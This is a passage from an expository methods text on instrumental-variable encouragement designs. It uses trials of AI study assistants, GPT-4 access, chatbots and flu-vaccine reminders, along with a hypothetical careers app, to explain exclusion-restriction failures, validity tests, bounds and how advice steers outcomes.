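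Sometimes the encouragement message itself contains advice. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, tested emails that encouraged econometrics students at a Chilean university to use an AI study assistant. One email, sent the day before the midterm, included a sample question about how to interpret the constant in a regression and the assistant's answer. A student could learn the answer from the email without opening the assistant.

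A message can also prompt people to do something other than use the adviser. On the morning of the midterm, another of the emails told students that the exam was at 6 pm. Some may have responded by opening a textbook. A careers app user might ignore the recommended course but update her CV because the reminder made her think about work.

Encouragement may lead people who already use the adviser to use it more, or differently. The emails raised the share of students who used the assistant by 11 percentage points and the average number of uses by 1.2. If new users accounted for all the extra use, they would have averaged about 11 uses each, compared with 3.5 among users in the control group. Existing users therefore probably accounted for much of the increase, though both estimates are imprecise. A yes-or-no measure of use would show no change in these students, so any benefit to them would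 count as a direct effect on always-followers.

Other people reject the advice, but it still affects what they do. A reminder might lead a never-follower to open the careers app, see "bookkeeping" and apply to an accountancy firm without taking the course. If she gets the job, her work matches the advice even though she didn't follow it. The sepsis experiment described earlier found a related effect, in which an AI changed people's choices by warning against some treatments without recommending any.

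Encouragement may also lead people to give up other help. Someone who gets messages from the careers app might cancel an appointment with a human careers adviser and then never enrol on the course. Her worse prospects would make the course look less useful than it is. But if a complier cancels the appointment because she has enrolled, losing that help is a consequence of following and belongs in the estimate. In a second trial, Gallegos sent emails about how to use the assistant. Students who got them rated the course readings 0.33 points less helpful on a five-point scale and lab sessions 0.22 points less helpful. Gallegos takes this as a sign that some students relied less on traditional materials, but the ratings do not show whether they read less or skipped labs.

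Finally, encouragement can change who reports an outcome. Suppose the careers company learns about people's jobs from a survey. Among the reminded never-followers, 50 who did not enter the recommended field are too annoyed to reply, and everyone else replies. The reminded group then reports 270 matches in 450 replies, or 60%, instead of 54%. The difference from the unreminded group becomes 10 points instead of 4, so the estimated effect of following is 10/0.4 = 25 points, two and a half times the true effect of 10 points.

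Encouragement can also change what people report. After several emails from their university about a study tool, students may be more willing to say that it helped them. This problem affects self-rated learning and well-being but not exam grades.

### When following is a matter of degree

An analyst can also create an exclusion failure by recording how much of the advice someone followed as a yes or no. Suppose the recommended course has two halves, each of which raises the match rate by 5 points, and the careers company counts people as followers only if they finish. In a new trial, a reminder leads 40% of users to start the course when they otherwise wouldn't have. Half of them finish and the rest drop out midway. The reminder doesn't change what anyone else does.

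The reminder raises the overall match rate by 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 3 points. Only 20% of users finish because of it, so the estimated effect of following is 3/0.2 = 15 points, although taking the whole course adds only 10. The estimate is too high because the dropouts gained 5 points without counting as followers, and the calculation attributes their gain to the people who finished.

Marshall (2016), in *Coarsening Bias*, gives a general formula. Let p_t be the share of people whom the instrument moves from below level t of the treatment to level t or above. Let β_t be the average effect on those people of going from level t − 1 to level t. If the analyst counts everyone at level k or above as treated, the estimate is

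β_k + (sum of p_t · β_t over every level t other than k) / p_k

For the course, level 1 is the first half, level 2 is the second half, and finishing means reaching level 2. The estimate is therefore 5 + (0.4 × 5)/0.2 = 15 points.

How much of this is bias depends on which effect the analyst wants to estimate. Marshall aims to estimate the effect of the last step alone, which is 5 points here. Andresen and Huber consider the effect of all the extra treatment that people who cross the threshold receive, which is 10 points.

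Marshall also distinguishes two versions of the exclusion restriction. Under the weak version, the instrument affects the outcome only by changing the amount of treatment, by any amount. The strong version also requires that the change move people across the analyst's threshold. The reminder in this example satisfies only the weak version.

If every step of a treatment pushes the outcome in the same direction, recording the treatment as yes or no can only exaggerate the effect of the step from no to yes. In a British study of education and voting, recording whether people had completed high school, instead of their years of schooling, tripled the estimated effect on voting Conservative. *Instrument Validity for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (2020) gives a numerical example in which this kind of simplification makes a valid instrument invalid.

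Randomised experiments can have this problem too. Marshall discusses one in which researchers mailed voters and used the mailing as an instrument for the voters' party identification. The letters may have moved some people towards a party without changing the allegiance they reported.

One remedy is to measure how much of the treatment each person takes. In the course example, the reminder raises the average number of halves taken by 0.6. Dividing the reminder's 3-point effect by 0.6 gives 5 points, the true effect of each half. *On the falsification of instrumental variable models for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2026) also recommends keeping a treatment's levels separate when it has several. If the steps between levels have different effects, though, the result is a weighted average of those effects in which people who move up two levels count twice.

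Counting how often people use an adviser does not help if what matters is how they use it. A student who asks an AI for 20 answers to copy has used it more than one who asks for five explanations, but may learn less.

### The same rise in use with different exam results

Gallegos's two trials took place in late 2025 in a compulsory econometrics course with 384 students. Gallegos had built an AI assistant on ChatGPT using notes, problem sets and past exams from ten earlier semesters. University rules prohibited restricting access to it, so the control groups could use it too.

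Before the midterm, a random third of the students got three emails encouraging them to use the assistant. Before the final exam, about half the students, chosen by a new lottery, got three emails about how to use it. These included prompts that students could paste in to have the assistant tutor them step by step without giving the final answer, provide practice questions and corrections, or check its own solution.

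The 95% intervals for exam grades are in brackets.

| | Encouragement emails | Guidance emails |
|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 303 | 289 |
| Share using the assistant in the control group | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Increase in that share | 11.2 points | 10.9 points |
| Increase in average number of uses | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Increase in perceived usefulness, out of 10 | 0.5, not statistically significant | 1.4 |
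| Increase in exam grade, in standard deviations | 0.05 (−0.17 to 0.28) | 0.22 (0.02 to 0.41) |

The guidance emails also raised the final exam pass rate by 12.8 percentage points, from 65% in the control group. Among business students, whose exam had two parts, the gains came in written answers, with no detectable change in multiple-choice scores. The share of students who reported using the assistant largely as a tutor rose by 10 percentage points.

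An analyst who treated the guidance emails as an instrument for using the assistant would divide their effect on grades by their effect on use. This gives 0.218/0.109, a gain of two standard deviations for each new user. The same division for passing gives 12.8/0.109, or 117 percentage points, but nobody's chance of passing can rise by more than 100. Chance may have contributed to the extreme figure, but the method was unsuitable because about half the students would have used the assistant anyway, and the emails were designed to change how they used it.

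Suppose instead that everyone who used the assistant after getting the guidance emails benefited equally. About 60% of the emailed students used it, so each user would have gained 0.218/0.596 = 0.37 standard deviations. The analyst would then have attributed the gains of all 60% to the 11% who were new users.

Gallegos avoided this mistake by changing the treatment from using the assistant to being exposed to the guidance, either through the emails or through other students. The guidance emails raised reported exposure by 58 points, from 35% in the control group. The estimated effect of exposure on grades was 0.39 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.74. (Dividing the two reported effects gives a slightly lower figure, 0.37.)

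Under this definition, a student who already used the assistant can count as a complier if the guidance changed how she used it. Gallegos describes the result as the effect of the whole guidance package and does not claim to isolate the effect of any one change in behaviour.

The new definition makes the exclusion restriction more plausible, but the estimate no longer shows whether the assistant itself helped. The prompts mentioned several topics, including probit and logit models and the assumptions behind regression. Since the emails came from the course coordinators, some students may have taken these topics as hints about the exam and revised them from their notes. That would count as an effect of exposure to the guidance, even if they never opened the assistant.

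Exposure is also self-reported. About 17% of the students not chosen to get the guidance emails said they had received them directly. They may have been thinking of the earlier emails, or a friend may have forwarded the new ones. Another 17% said someone had shared the advice with them. If the guidance helped these students, the difference between the two groups understates its benefit.

Gallegos concludes that guidance matters more than adoption. The trials suggest this but do not establish it, because nobody randomised students between the two kinds of email for the same exam. The final exam came later and mattered more to students. The two effects on grades also differ by only 0.17 standard deviations, with a standard error of roughly 0.15, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

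### An offer that changed who sat the exam

Encouragement can also change whether researchers observe an outcome. *The GPT Surprise* (Nie, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in a free online coding course in 2023. Of the 5,831 students still active after the first week, the researchers randomly chose 3,581 to get access to GPT-4 on the course website. These students got an email about it and saw a new button, while the other 2,250 got neither. Nine days later, all students could sit an optional exam.

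The offer of GPT-4 seems to have discouraged students from taking part in the course, even though only 14.2% of those with access used it before the exam. Of the students with access, 44.1% sat the exam, compared with 48.4% of the control group, a difference of 4.3 percentage points with an interval from 1.7 to 6.9. Students with access were also 4.6 points less likely to complete the following week's homework. This surprised the researchers because engagement had risen when earlier experiments in the same course announced new tools in the same way.

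If the offer affected participation only through use of GPT-4, using it would have reduced a student's chance of sitting the exam by about 30 percentage points (4.3/0.142). Since 62.4% of users sat the exam, about 93% of them would have sat it without GPT-4. That is almost twice the rate in the control group, though users had been only slightly more active than other students beforehand. It is much more likely that the offer discouraged some students who never used GPT-4 from sitting the exam, which would violate the exclusion restriction for participation.

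Nie and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for this. Reading about a capable AI may have made students worry about their job prospects or feel discouraged by their own slower progress. Students who distrusted AI may have disliked finding it in a course built around human teachers. Others may have left to learn from the public version of ChatGPT, in which case the records would wrongly show them as not using AI. The effect may also have differed between countries. Among 180 students from the least developed countries, those with access were more likely to sit the exam (42.3% against 27.5%), but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

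The researchers nonetheless estimated that GPT-4 improved its users' exam scores. They assumed, reasonably in their view, that the offer could affect scores only by leading students to use GPT-4. When they included only students who sat the exam, the estimated gain was 4.5 points out of 100 (90% interval −0.3 to 9.7). When they used a model to fill in the missing scores, it was 6.9 points (90% interval 0.3 to 14.1). Neither estimate was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of statistical tests.

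The first estimate depends on who sat the exam. The average score was 87.0 among students with access and 86.1 in the control group. Suppose GPT-4 taught students nothing, and the offer only deterred 4.3 in every 100 students from sitting the exam. If those students would have averaged about 77, their absence alone would have raised the average from 86.1 to 87.0. A score of 77 is less than half a standard deviation below the control group's average, which seems plausible for students an email could deter. If the offer deterred stronger students instead, the comparison would understate GPT-4's benefit.

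Filling in the missing scores does not remove the problem. The model predicted them from students' backgrounds and earlier participation, which assumes that students who were alike in these ways would have done equally well whether or not they chose to sit the exam. Adjusting for differences between followers and non-followers requires a very similar assumption, which random encouragement was supposed to make unnecessary.

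Nie and colleagues also compared students who had access to GPT-4 but did not use it with the control group. Among those who sat the exam, the non-users scored 0.54 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They took this as a sign that the offer had little effect on the scores of students who didn't use GPT-4. But about 80% of the exam-takers with access were non-users, so a direct effect of 0.54 points on them would account for 0.54 × 0.8/0.2, or about 2 points, of the estimated 4.5-point gain. The comparison is also uneven, because the control group includes students who would have used GPT-4 if offered it.

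The trial is therefore good evidence that this offer reduced participation, and weak evidence that using GPT-4 improved anyone's coding.

### One lottery and a conversation with many features

Researchers may also want to know which feature of a conversation with an AI affects people. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) imagine a trial in which people are randomly assigned to a civil or an uncivil chatbot and then report their views of democratic institutions. Random assignment lets researchers estimate the effect of getting one chatbot instead of the other. To estimate the effect of incivility, they might score each conversation for incivility and use the assigned chatbot as an instrument for the score.

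The exclusion restriction would then require the two chatbots to affect people's opinions only through incivility. But conversations with an uncivil chatbot may also be shorter or more emotional, and people may trust it less. Fresh and Shin argue that the restriction may fail unless the researcher has enough instruments for all the features that matter.

Suppose the careers company randomly gives users a warm or a curt chatbot. The warm one scores one point higher for warmth, keeps people talking for five minutes longer and raises the match rate by 4 points. If a is the effect of a point of warmth and b the effect of a minute of conversation, then

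a + 5b = 4

Warmth might account for the whole improvement (a = 4, b = 0), or each extra minute might add 0.8 points while warmth adds nothing. Many other combinations would fit equally well. If the company ignored length and used the lottery as an instrument for warmth, it would estimate warmth's effect as 4 points whichever combination was true.

A second lottery could help. Suppose the company also randomizes the time limit, and five extra minutes with the same warmth raise the match rate by 1 point. Then b is 0.2 and a is 3. This works only if warmth and length are the only features that matter and each has the same effect on everyone. A third feature, such as how confident the chatbot sounds, would require a third source of variation.

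People also help shape the conversations they have. In Fresh and Shin's example, a therapist calms the uncivil chatbot down, while an internet troll trades insults with it. Incivility may draw some people into a conversation and drive others away, so using the chatbot as an instrument for engagement could violate monotonicity as well as exclusion.

The AI Security Institute's trial randomly gave the chatbot access to some participants' personal details, which raised the share who followed its advice by 4.1 percentage points. An analyst could use that access as an instrument for following, but it may also have made the advice more relevant or the conversation more pleasant. The instrumental-variable estimate divides the difference in average well-being by 0.041, so it would multiply any direct effect of access on that average by about 24.

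## How exclusion failures can be detected, bounded or prevented

Researchers can sometimes estimate whether an encouragement affected people whose choices it didn't change. *Assessing the effect of an influenza vaccine in an encouragement design* (Hirano, Imbens and colleagues, 2000) did this with data from an American primary-care practice. Between 1978 and 1980, randomly chosen doctors there got a computer-generated reminder whenever a patient eligible for the flu vaccine had an appointment. The reanalysis covers 2,893 patients in 1980, a year of severe flu.

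Among patients whose doctors got reminders, 30.7% had the vaccine and 7.8% later went into hospital with respiratory problems. Among patients whose doctors got no reminders, the figures were 19.0% and 9.2%. Vaccinated patients were older than unvaccinated patients and more often had chronic lung disease. A raw comparison of these two groups, which ignores those differences, would have suggested that the vaccine did nothing (8.4% against 8.5% went into hospital).

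The trial's original investigators thought greater use of the vaccine most likely explained the difference between the randomised groups. If that was the only reason, the vaccine cut compliers' risk of going into hospital from 12.1% to 3.9%. But a reminder might also lead a doctor to vaccinate earlier in the season, advise a patient on avoiding infection or prescribe something else.

### Patients who would have had the vaccine anyway

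About 19% of the patients were always-followers. The reminder did not change whether they had the vaccine, so any effect it had on them would violate the exclusion restriction.

That effect is hard to measure because nobody can tell the always-followers in the reminder group from the vaccinated compliers.

Hirano and colleagues used a statistical model with two parts. The first predicts a patient's type, such as always-follower or never-follower, from age and lung disease. The second predicts the chance of going into hospital from those traits, the patient's type and whether the doctor got a reminder. A computer guesses everyone's type, re-estimates the model from those guesses, and repeats both steps many thousands of times. The researchers could impose the exclusion restriction on always-followers, never-followers, both or neither.

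The table shows the reminder's estimated effect on the risk of going into hospital, in percentage points, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Exclusion assumed for | Compliers | Always-followers | Never-followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups | −8.2 (6.8) | 0 by assumption | 0 by assumption |
| Never-followers only | −3.7 (7.8) | −5.3 (3.2) | 0 by assumption |
| Always-followers only | −19.6 (14.7) | 0 by assumption | 2.2 (2.6) |
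| Neither group | −16.8 (16.1) | −5.8 (3.3) | 2.5 (2.7) |

The researchers prefer the second row. They argue that a doctor who doesn't think a patient needs the vaccine is unlikely to take other precautions, so the reminders probably did not affect never-followers. In that row, always-followers account for 0.19 × 5.3 = 1.0 of the 1.4 points by which reminders reduced hospital visits. Most of the benefit would then have gone to patients who would have been vaccinated anyway.

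This result depends heavily on the model. Its estimates imply that about 7.1% of the vaccinated patients in the reminder group went into hospital, based on rates of 6.1% among always-followers and 8.7% among compliers. But rates of 11.4% among always-followers and almost zero among compliers would give the same overall rate, and 11.4% is the model's estimate for always-followers without reminders. If those were the true rates, the exclusion restriction would hold, and the vaccine would have protected compliers almost perfectly.

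The model's starting assumptions also favour the first division. They act like adding 30 imaginary patients, half of whom go into hospital. Five of the 30 are compliers with reminders. That group has only about 170 real patients, so the imaginary ones pull the group's estimated hospital rate away from zero. Hirano and colleagues show that the starting assumptions alone leave the effects very uncertain, but even weak assumptions can matter when the data fit two answers about equally well. The researchers also had no record of which patients shared a doctor, so the standard deviations may be too small.

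The study is therefore a good reason to doubt the exclusion restriction in this trial, but it doesn't show that the restriction failed. Finding no effect on always-followers and never-followers wouldn't have shown that it held, either. Compliers' doctors might still have taken other precautions, and the estimated effect of the vaccine would then include the effects of those precautions.

### What the data can rule out without a model

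Imbens and Angrist wrote in 1994 that the assumptions behind an instrument were untestable even when the instrument was random. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (1995), in *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables*, showed that some data contradict them. For the careers app, one form of Pearl's *instrumental inequality* is

P(F = 0, Y = 0 | Z = 0) + P(F = 0, Y = 1 | Z = 1) ≤ 1

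The first term is the share of unreminded users who neither follow nor match, and the second is the share of reminded users who match without following. If the exclusion restriction holds, a reminder doesn't change whether a user would match without following, so each user can count toward only one term and the sum can't exceed 1. Three similar inequalities cover the other combinations of following and matching.

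In the original reminder trial, the sum is 240/500 + 60/500 = 0.6. Even if the reminder got every never-follower into the recommended field, the sum would be only 240/500 + 200/500 = 0.88. The inequality can therefore miss very large direct effects. *Testing Exclusion and Shape Restrictions in Potential Outcomes Models* (2025) shows that no stronger test is possible without further assumptions when the treatment and instrument are both yes-or-no.

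Assuming there are no defiers allows a stricter test. A reminder then adds compliers to the followers without removing anyone, so neither the number of followers who match nor the number who don't can fall. Among non-followers, neither number can rise, because compliers leave the group. Subtracting the counts in one half of the trial from those in the other gives the implied number of compliers with each outcome.

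| | Reminded | Not reminded | Implied compliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow and match | 210 | 90 | 120 |
| Follow and don't match | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| Don't follow but match | 60 | 160 | 100 |
| Don't follow and don't match | 140 | 240 | 100 |

A negative number in the last column would mean that at least one assumption was false. *A Test for Instrument Validity* (Kitagawa, 2015) presents a formal test of this condition that also works for outcomes such as earnings, where the condition must hold for every range of values.

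Suppose again that the reminder raises never-followers' match rate from 30% to 35%. The 60 in the table becomes 70, and the implied number of compliers falls from 100 to 90, which is still possible. The data pass the test, even though the estimated effect of following is 15 points instead of 10. The test would detect a direct effect on never-followers only if it raised their match rate above 80%. It could never detect a direct effect on compliers alone. If the reminder itself raised compliers' match rate from 60% to 70%, the first two implied numbers would be 140 and 60, and the estimate would be 20 points.

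The test is more sensitive when there are few compliers. Suppose a weaker reminder persuades only 20 of the 200 compliers in each half, so the other 180 count as never-followers. Without direct effects, 150 of the 380 reminded non-followers would match. A direct effect of 5 points adds 19 matches, for a total of 169. Only 160 unreminded non-followers match, which implies −9 matches among the compliers, so the data fail the test. The estimated effect of following would be 105 points, which is impossible for the same reason as the 117 points from the econometrics emails. However, a difference of 9 matches could easily be due to chance, and the company would need about 17,000 users for an 80% chance of detecting it.

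The flu trial comes close to failing this test. In Hirano and colleagues' preferred estimates, about 2.2% of patients were both vaccinated and hospitalized, whether or not their doctors got reminders. This implies that almost no vaccinated compliers were hospitalized, although compliers were about 12% of all patients. Allowing for chance, up to about 9% of vaccinated compliers could have been hospitalized, so the data alone can't settle the question.

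*Testing instrument validity for LATE identification based on inequality moment constraints*, by Huber and Mellace, uses averages instead. Suppose the careers company records weekly hours worked in the recommended field, and a third of the reminded followers work 10 hours, a third 20 and a third 35. Enrolment figures show that always-followers make up a third of this group, so their average must lie between 10 and 35 hours. If the unreminded followers, who are all always-followers, average 38 hours, at least one assumption is wrong. But the test would miss a reminder that raised always-followers' average from 20 hours to 30.

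A failed test doesn't show which assumption is wrong. *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Słoczyński, Sun and Uysal, 2026) applied these conditions to three well-known instruments. It found no evidence against a lottery for health insurance in Oregon (p = 0.99996) or eligibility for a workplace pension plan (p = 0.997). It rejected a lenient bail judge in Philadelphia as an instrument for detention before trial (p = 0.0001), but defiers were already likely in that case, as with the two officials who screen applicants for a social programme. When a lottery is fair and the control group has no access to the treatment, a failed test points to a violation of the exclusion restriction.

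The high p-values don't validate the other two instruments. Słoczyński and colleagues point out that passing is especially uninformative when the first stage is strong, and that the data would pass automatically if everyone complied. A direct effect may also occur in only one kind of user and not show up in the overall totals. *Instrument Validity Tests with Causal Forests* (Farbmacher, Guber and Klaassen, 2022) uses machine learning to search for such groups. According to *Testing IV Validity and LATE Interpretation Using Flexible Covariate Specifications* (Krumme and Westphal, 2026), researchers still rarely use any of these tests, partly because most of them work poorly with many background traits.

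### People whom encouragement cannot move

A more direct check is to encourage people who cannot follow the advice. Suppose the careers app has users in towns where nobody offers its courses, and the company sends reminders to a random half of them. Since none of them can enrol, any difference in match rates must be due to chance or a direct effect of the reminder.

The company has to choose this group by something settled before the lottery, such as where users live. The Alibaba agents who never used the assistant were a less reliable check because they selected themselves after getting access.

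If reminders raise the match rate by 1 point in these towns, and the company assumes the direct effect is the same elsewhere, it can subtract that point from the overall effect of 4 points. The estimated effect of following the advice is then (4 − 1)/0.4 = 7.5 points. *Beyond plausibly exogenous* (van Kippersluis and Rietveld, 2018) recommends a version of this approach that also allows for uncertainty about the direct effect.

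The assumption that the direct effect carries over could easily be wrong. Towns without courses may have fewer jobs, so a reminder that made people think about work would have less effect there. A reminder about an unavailable course might annoy people, or send them to a rival course that other users would not have needed. Even where courses are available, compliers who are busy studying may have less time to act on the reminder in other ways.

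The check also needs a large sample. To measure the direct effect to within one percentage point, the company would need about 38,000 users who could not enrol. With only 1,000, the margin of error would be about 6 points, which is more than the whole effect of the reminder.

### Working with a range of direct effects

If the company can't measure the direct effect, it can assume that it lies within a range. Conley, Hansen and Rossi (2012), in *Plausibly Exogenous*, developed methods for this and applied them to pension saving, the demand for margarine and the returns to schooling. Let γ be the reminder's average direct effect on all users, in percentage points. Then

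LATE = (intention-to-treat effect − γ) / first stage = (4 − γ) / 0.4

If the direct effect γ is 0, the LATE is 10 points, and if γ is 2 points, the LATE is 5. The company can therefore report that following the advice raises compliers' match rate by 5 to 10 points if the direct effect is between 0 and 2 points. The direct effect would have to reach 4 points for following the advice to have no benefit.

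This range does not account for chance. With 1,000 users, the 95% interval runs from −5.5 to 25.5 points if γ is 0 and from −10.5 to 20.5 if γ is 2, so an interval that allows for both runs from −10.5 to 25.5. More users would reduce the uncertainty due to chance but not the 5-point range. If the first stage were only 4 points, the same assumption about γ would produce a range 50 points wide.

An analyst who thinks some values of γ are more likely than others can use a probability distribution instead of a range. Either choice needs a justification from outside the trial, such as the results from towns without courses. If the analyst chooses a range because it keeps the estimate above zero, the analysis can't show whether the estimate would stay above zero under a plausible exclusion failure.

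Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl's *Universal Formulas for Treatment Effects from Noncompliance Data* (1996) covers a different uncertainty, about how following affects people who aren't compliers. It gives the narrowest limits that the data allow for the average effect on everyone. In the careers app's reminded group, 42% of users followed and matched, and 40% did not follow. If everyone followed, the match rate would therefore be between 42% and 82%. In the unreminded group, 32% matched without following and 20% followed, so if nobody followed, the match rate would be between 32% and 52%. The average effect of following is therefore between 42 − 52 = −10 points and 82 − 32 = 50 points.

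These limits are the same as before. This calculation still assumes the exclusion restriction, but it doesn't assume that there are no defiers. If the reminder could also have a direct effect of 0 to 2 points, the lower limit for following without a reminder would fall to −12 points. That change is smaller than the 5 points for the LATE because this calculation doesn't divide by the first stage, but the limits were already too wide to be much use.

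### Designing a cleaner encouragement

The careers company could reduce bias from direct effects by sending the control group a placebo message of the same length and warmth that doesn't mention the course. Suppose any friendly message about work raises the match rate by 1 point. The match rate would then be 55% with the reminder, 51% with the placebo and 50% with no message. Comparing the reminder with no message gives an estimate of 5/0.4 = 12.5 points, while comparing it with the placebo gives the correct estimate of 4/0.4 = 10 points.

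A placebo message can't cancel out the effects of content specific to the reminder, such as the name of a field that prompts someone to apply for jobs there. It also makes the trial less useful for deciding whether to send reminders, since the alternative is usually no message. Adding a third group that gets no message would fix this second problem but require more participants.

Encouragements with different content offer another check. Suppose one reminder raises enrolment by 40 points and the match rate by 5, while another raises them by 20 and 3. The separate estimates are 12.5 and 15 points. If both reminders have the same direct effect γ, and following has the same average effect β on both sets of compliers, then

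0.4β + γ = 5 and 0.2β + γ = 3

so β is 10 points and γ is 1. But the estimates could also differ because the two reminders persuaded different people, as with the fee waiver, and the enrolment figures can't distinguish these explanations. The comparison between reminders is also less precise than a comparison with no reminder, because enrolment differs by only 20 points instead of 40.

Health researchers have run trials with many different messages, but they were testing which messages increase vaccination rather than the vaccine's effects. The trial in *Effect of Personalized Messages Sent by a Health System’s Patient Portal* had six groups, with different combinations of a letter asking for a commitment and reminders that stressed either gains or losses. *Effects of Ownership Text Message Wording and Reminders* describes part of a larger trial that had 19 message groups and a control group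 and needed the patients of two large health systems.

Blinding prevents people from reacting to the group they are in. GeoMatch's developers could hide the source of a recommendation from placement officers, but an encouragement works only if someone notices it. Hirano and colleagues call blinding typically impossible in encouragement designs. A company can still blind the staff who record outcomes. If it is randomising access, it can also reveal which version people have only when they log in, as in the drug insurance trial, so that those who never log in can't react to their assignment. However, this removes any incentive an attractive offer might have given people to log in, and those who do log in still find out what they got.

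Researchers also need outcomes for everyone, including people who ignored the messages or left the service. *ITT Analysis of Randomized Encouragement Design Studies with Missing-Data* (Zhou, Wang and Li, 2005) develops ways to estimate effects when some outcomes are missing from a flu vaccine trial, but any such method needs assumptions about the people with missing data. Official employment or medical records don't depend on survey replies, but they can be expensive, usually require permission and may also have gaps. For instance, *Video and Infographic Messages From Primary Care Physicians and Influenza Vaccination Rates* notes that some patients may have had vaccinations that the linked records missed.

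The same trial shows why use should be recorded automatically. Doctors sent patients a video about the flu vaccine, and a questionnaire was the only way to find out who had watched it. Only 36.6% of patients opened the questionnaire, and 13.6% of those said they had watched the video. The researchers suspected that many more had watched it without answering.

An AI adviser's logs can show how long people used it and which suggestions they opened, so an analyst need not record following advice as a yes or no. *Two stage least squares estimation of average causal effects* mentions an experiment that encouraged people to prepare for an American graduate school admissions test, where hours of study would be a natural measure. But logging everything people do reduces their privacy and may change how they behave.

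Detailed measurement of the treatment also makes the exclusion restriction harder to test. Pearl reports a proof by Huy Cao that if the treatment is continuous and the instrument is discrete, as a reminder is, any data could be consistent with the exclusion restriction. Grouping the amounts of treatment into a few levels makes some tests possible again, but could bring back the errors that grouping causes.

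### When to report only the effect of encouragement

A study that can't justify the exclusion restriction can still report the intention-to-treat effect. Estimating that effect requires random assignment of the encouragement, outcomes for everyone and no interference between participants, but it doesn't matter how the encouragement affected outcomes.

The intention-to-treat effect is the better answer when the decision is about the encouragement itself. A hospital deciding whether to keep reminding its doctors about flu vaccination can use the 1.4-point fall in hospital visits even if most of the fall came from earlier vaccination or better advice. The intention-to-treat effect is also safer to rely on when direct effects could be about as large as it is, or when the first stage is very small.

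If the encouragement has effects of its own, the intention-to-treat effect can overstate what the treatment does. Researchers often treat it as a cautious estimate because it includes people who never took the treatment. Hirano and colleagues' preferred estimates attribute about 0.4 of the 1.4 points to compliers, and even that part may not be due to the vaccine. A health service deciding whether to buy more vaccine would therefore need other evidence, even if it were confident that the reminders worked.

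## What encouragement designs can show about steering

If reminders affect users only by getting them to enrol, the careers company can use its lottery to learn about the app as well as the course. The outcome in the trial is a match, so the 10-point effect on compliers is influence, meaning that following the advice made it come true more often. The company can also estimate how often the advice would have come true for compliers if they had not followed it.

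### Compliers' match rates with and without following

*Estimating Outcome Distributions for Compliers in Instrumental Variables Models* (Imbens and Rubin, 1997) showed that the usual assumptions let an analyst estimate compliers' outcomes with and without treatment separately, as well as the difference. The analyst does this by subtracting one half of the trial from the other, as in the test for hidden direct effects.

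Among users who enrolled, 210 reminded ones and 90 unreminded ones matched, which leaves 120 matches for the 200 reminded compliers, a rate of 60%. Among users who did not enrol, 160 unreminded ones and 60 reminded ones matched, which leaves 100 matches for the 200 unreminded compliers, a rate of 50%. In symbols,

E[Y(1) | complier] = {P(F = 1, Y = 1 | Z = 1) − P(F = 1, Y = 1 | Z = 0)} / π_C = (0.42 − 0.18)/0.4 = 0.60

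E[Y(0) | complier] = {P(F = 0, Y = 1 | Z = 0) − P(F = 0, Y = 1 | Z = 1)} / π_C = (0.32 − 0.12)/0.4 = 0.50

The 50% is the rate among compliers when they do not follow the advice, and the other 10 percentage points come from the advice's influence. With only 1,000 users, neither rate is estimated precisely. The 95% interval for the 50% rate runs from about 38% to 62%.

The two rates don't show how many compliers changed fields because they followed the advice. Following it may have moved 10 in every 100 into the recommended field and nobody out, or it may have moved 50 in and 40 out, if many people took the care course and discovered that they hated care work. Imbens and Rubin make this point with the same percentages, for two medical treatments. They argue that the difference rarely matters to a patient choosing between treatments, because patients can't tell which group they belong to. It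 matters more for judging an adviser, because changing 90 careers in every 100 is a much bigger intervention than changing 10.

Separate rates can also show where a surprising estimate comes from. Imbens and Rubin studied how finishing twelve years of school affected the earnings of 162,515 American men. Their instrument was season of birth, which affected how long the law kept the men in school. The raw comparison suggested that finishing raised weekly earnings by about 48%, and the instrumental estimate was about 92%. Compliers who left early earned about as much as never-takers, which seems reasonable. But compliers who finished appeared to earn about 27% more than always-takers, who also finished. Only 2% of the men were compliers, and the calculation implied that the number of compliers at some earnings levels was negative. When Imbens and Rubin ruled out negative numbers, most of the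 27% disappeared and the estimated effect of finishing school fell to between 52% and 65%.

### What the company has to record

Researchers can tell whether a person's career matches the app's recommendation only if the app has made one for that person. In the reminder trial every user sees a recommendation, but the company might instead use the lottery to decide who gets access to the app. The app would then have to generate a recommendation for each person without access and withhold it, as GeoMatch's developers did for their control group.

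The app also has to use the same information in both groups. Suppose it asks people with access twenty questions but has only the postcodes of everyone else. If it can predict 60% of careers from the answers but only 50% from postcodes, the match rates would differ by 10 points even if the app influenced nobody. The company could avoid this by asking everyone the questions before the lottery. That is harder with a chatbot that develops its recommendation during a conversation, since people without access never have the conversation.

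Match rates were misleading when the lottery determined which field to recommend, because one field was more popular than the other. Here the app's recommendations don't depend on the lottery, so both halves have the same mix of recommended fields, apart from chance differences.

The company must also compare the 50% with the score of an uninformed recommendation before crediting the app with any foresight. A coin toss would score 50% here too, so none of that score is evidence of foresight.

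Even a higher figure might not show foresight, because compliers, like always-followers, partly sort themselves after hearing the recommendation. If an app chose its recommendations by coin toss, its compliers could still match 60% of the time without following. The company could measure this effect by running the same reminder lottery with a coin-tossing version of the app, although people might respond differently to that version if they knew how it worked.

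If none of the app's users followed its advice, its match rate would be between 32% and 52%, as calculated earlier. A coin flip would match 50% of the time, so the app's foresight is between −18 and 2 percentage points, which rules out its being a good forecaster.

### Two advisers with identical followers

Now suppose the company tests two versions of the app, a forecaster and a steering adviser, on 1,000 users each. Always-followers and never-followers are the same as before. Compliers match 60% of the time when they follow the advice, whichever version they have. When they don't follow it, they match 60% of the time with the forecaster and 20% with the steering adviser.

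If the company reminds everyone, all 600 always-followers and compliers enrol. Under either version, they have 180 + 240 = 420 matches, a rate of 70%, while the 400 never-followers match 30% of the time. The two apps' records look the same, and a larger sample would not help tell them apart.

A reminder lottery separates them:

| | Forecaster | Steering adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Match rate among reminded followers | 70% | 70% |
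| Match rate among reminded non-followers | 30% | 30% |
| Match rate among unreminded followers | 90% | 90% |
| Match rate among unreminded non-followers | 45% | 25% |
| Match rate among all reminded users | 54% | 54% |
| Match rate among all unreminded users | 54% | 38% |
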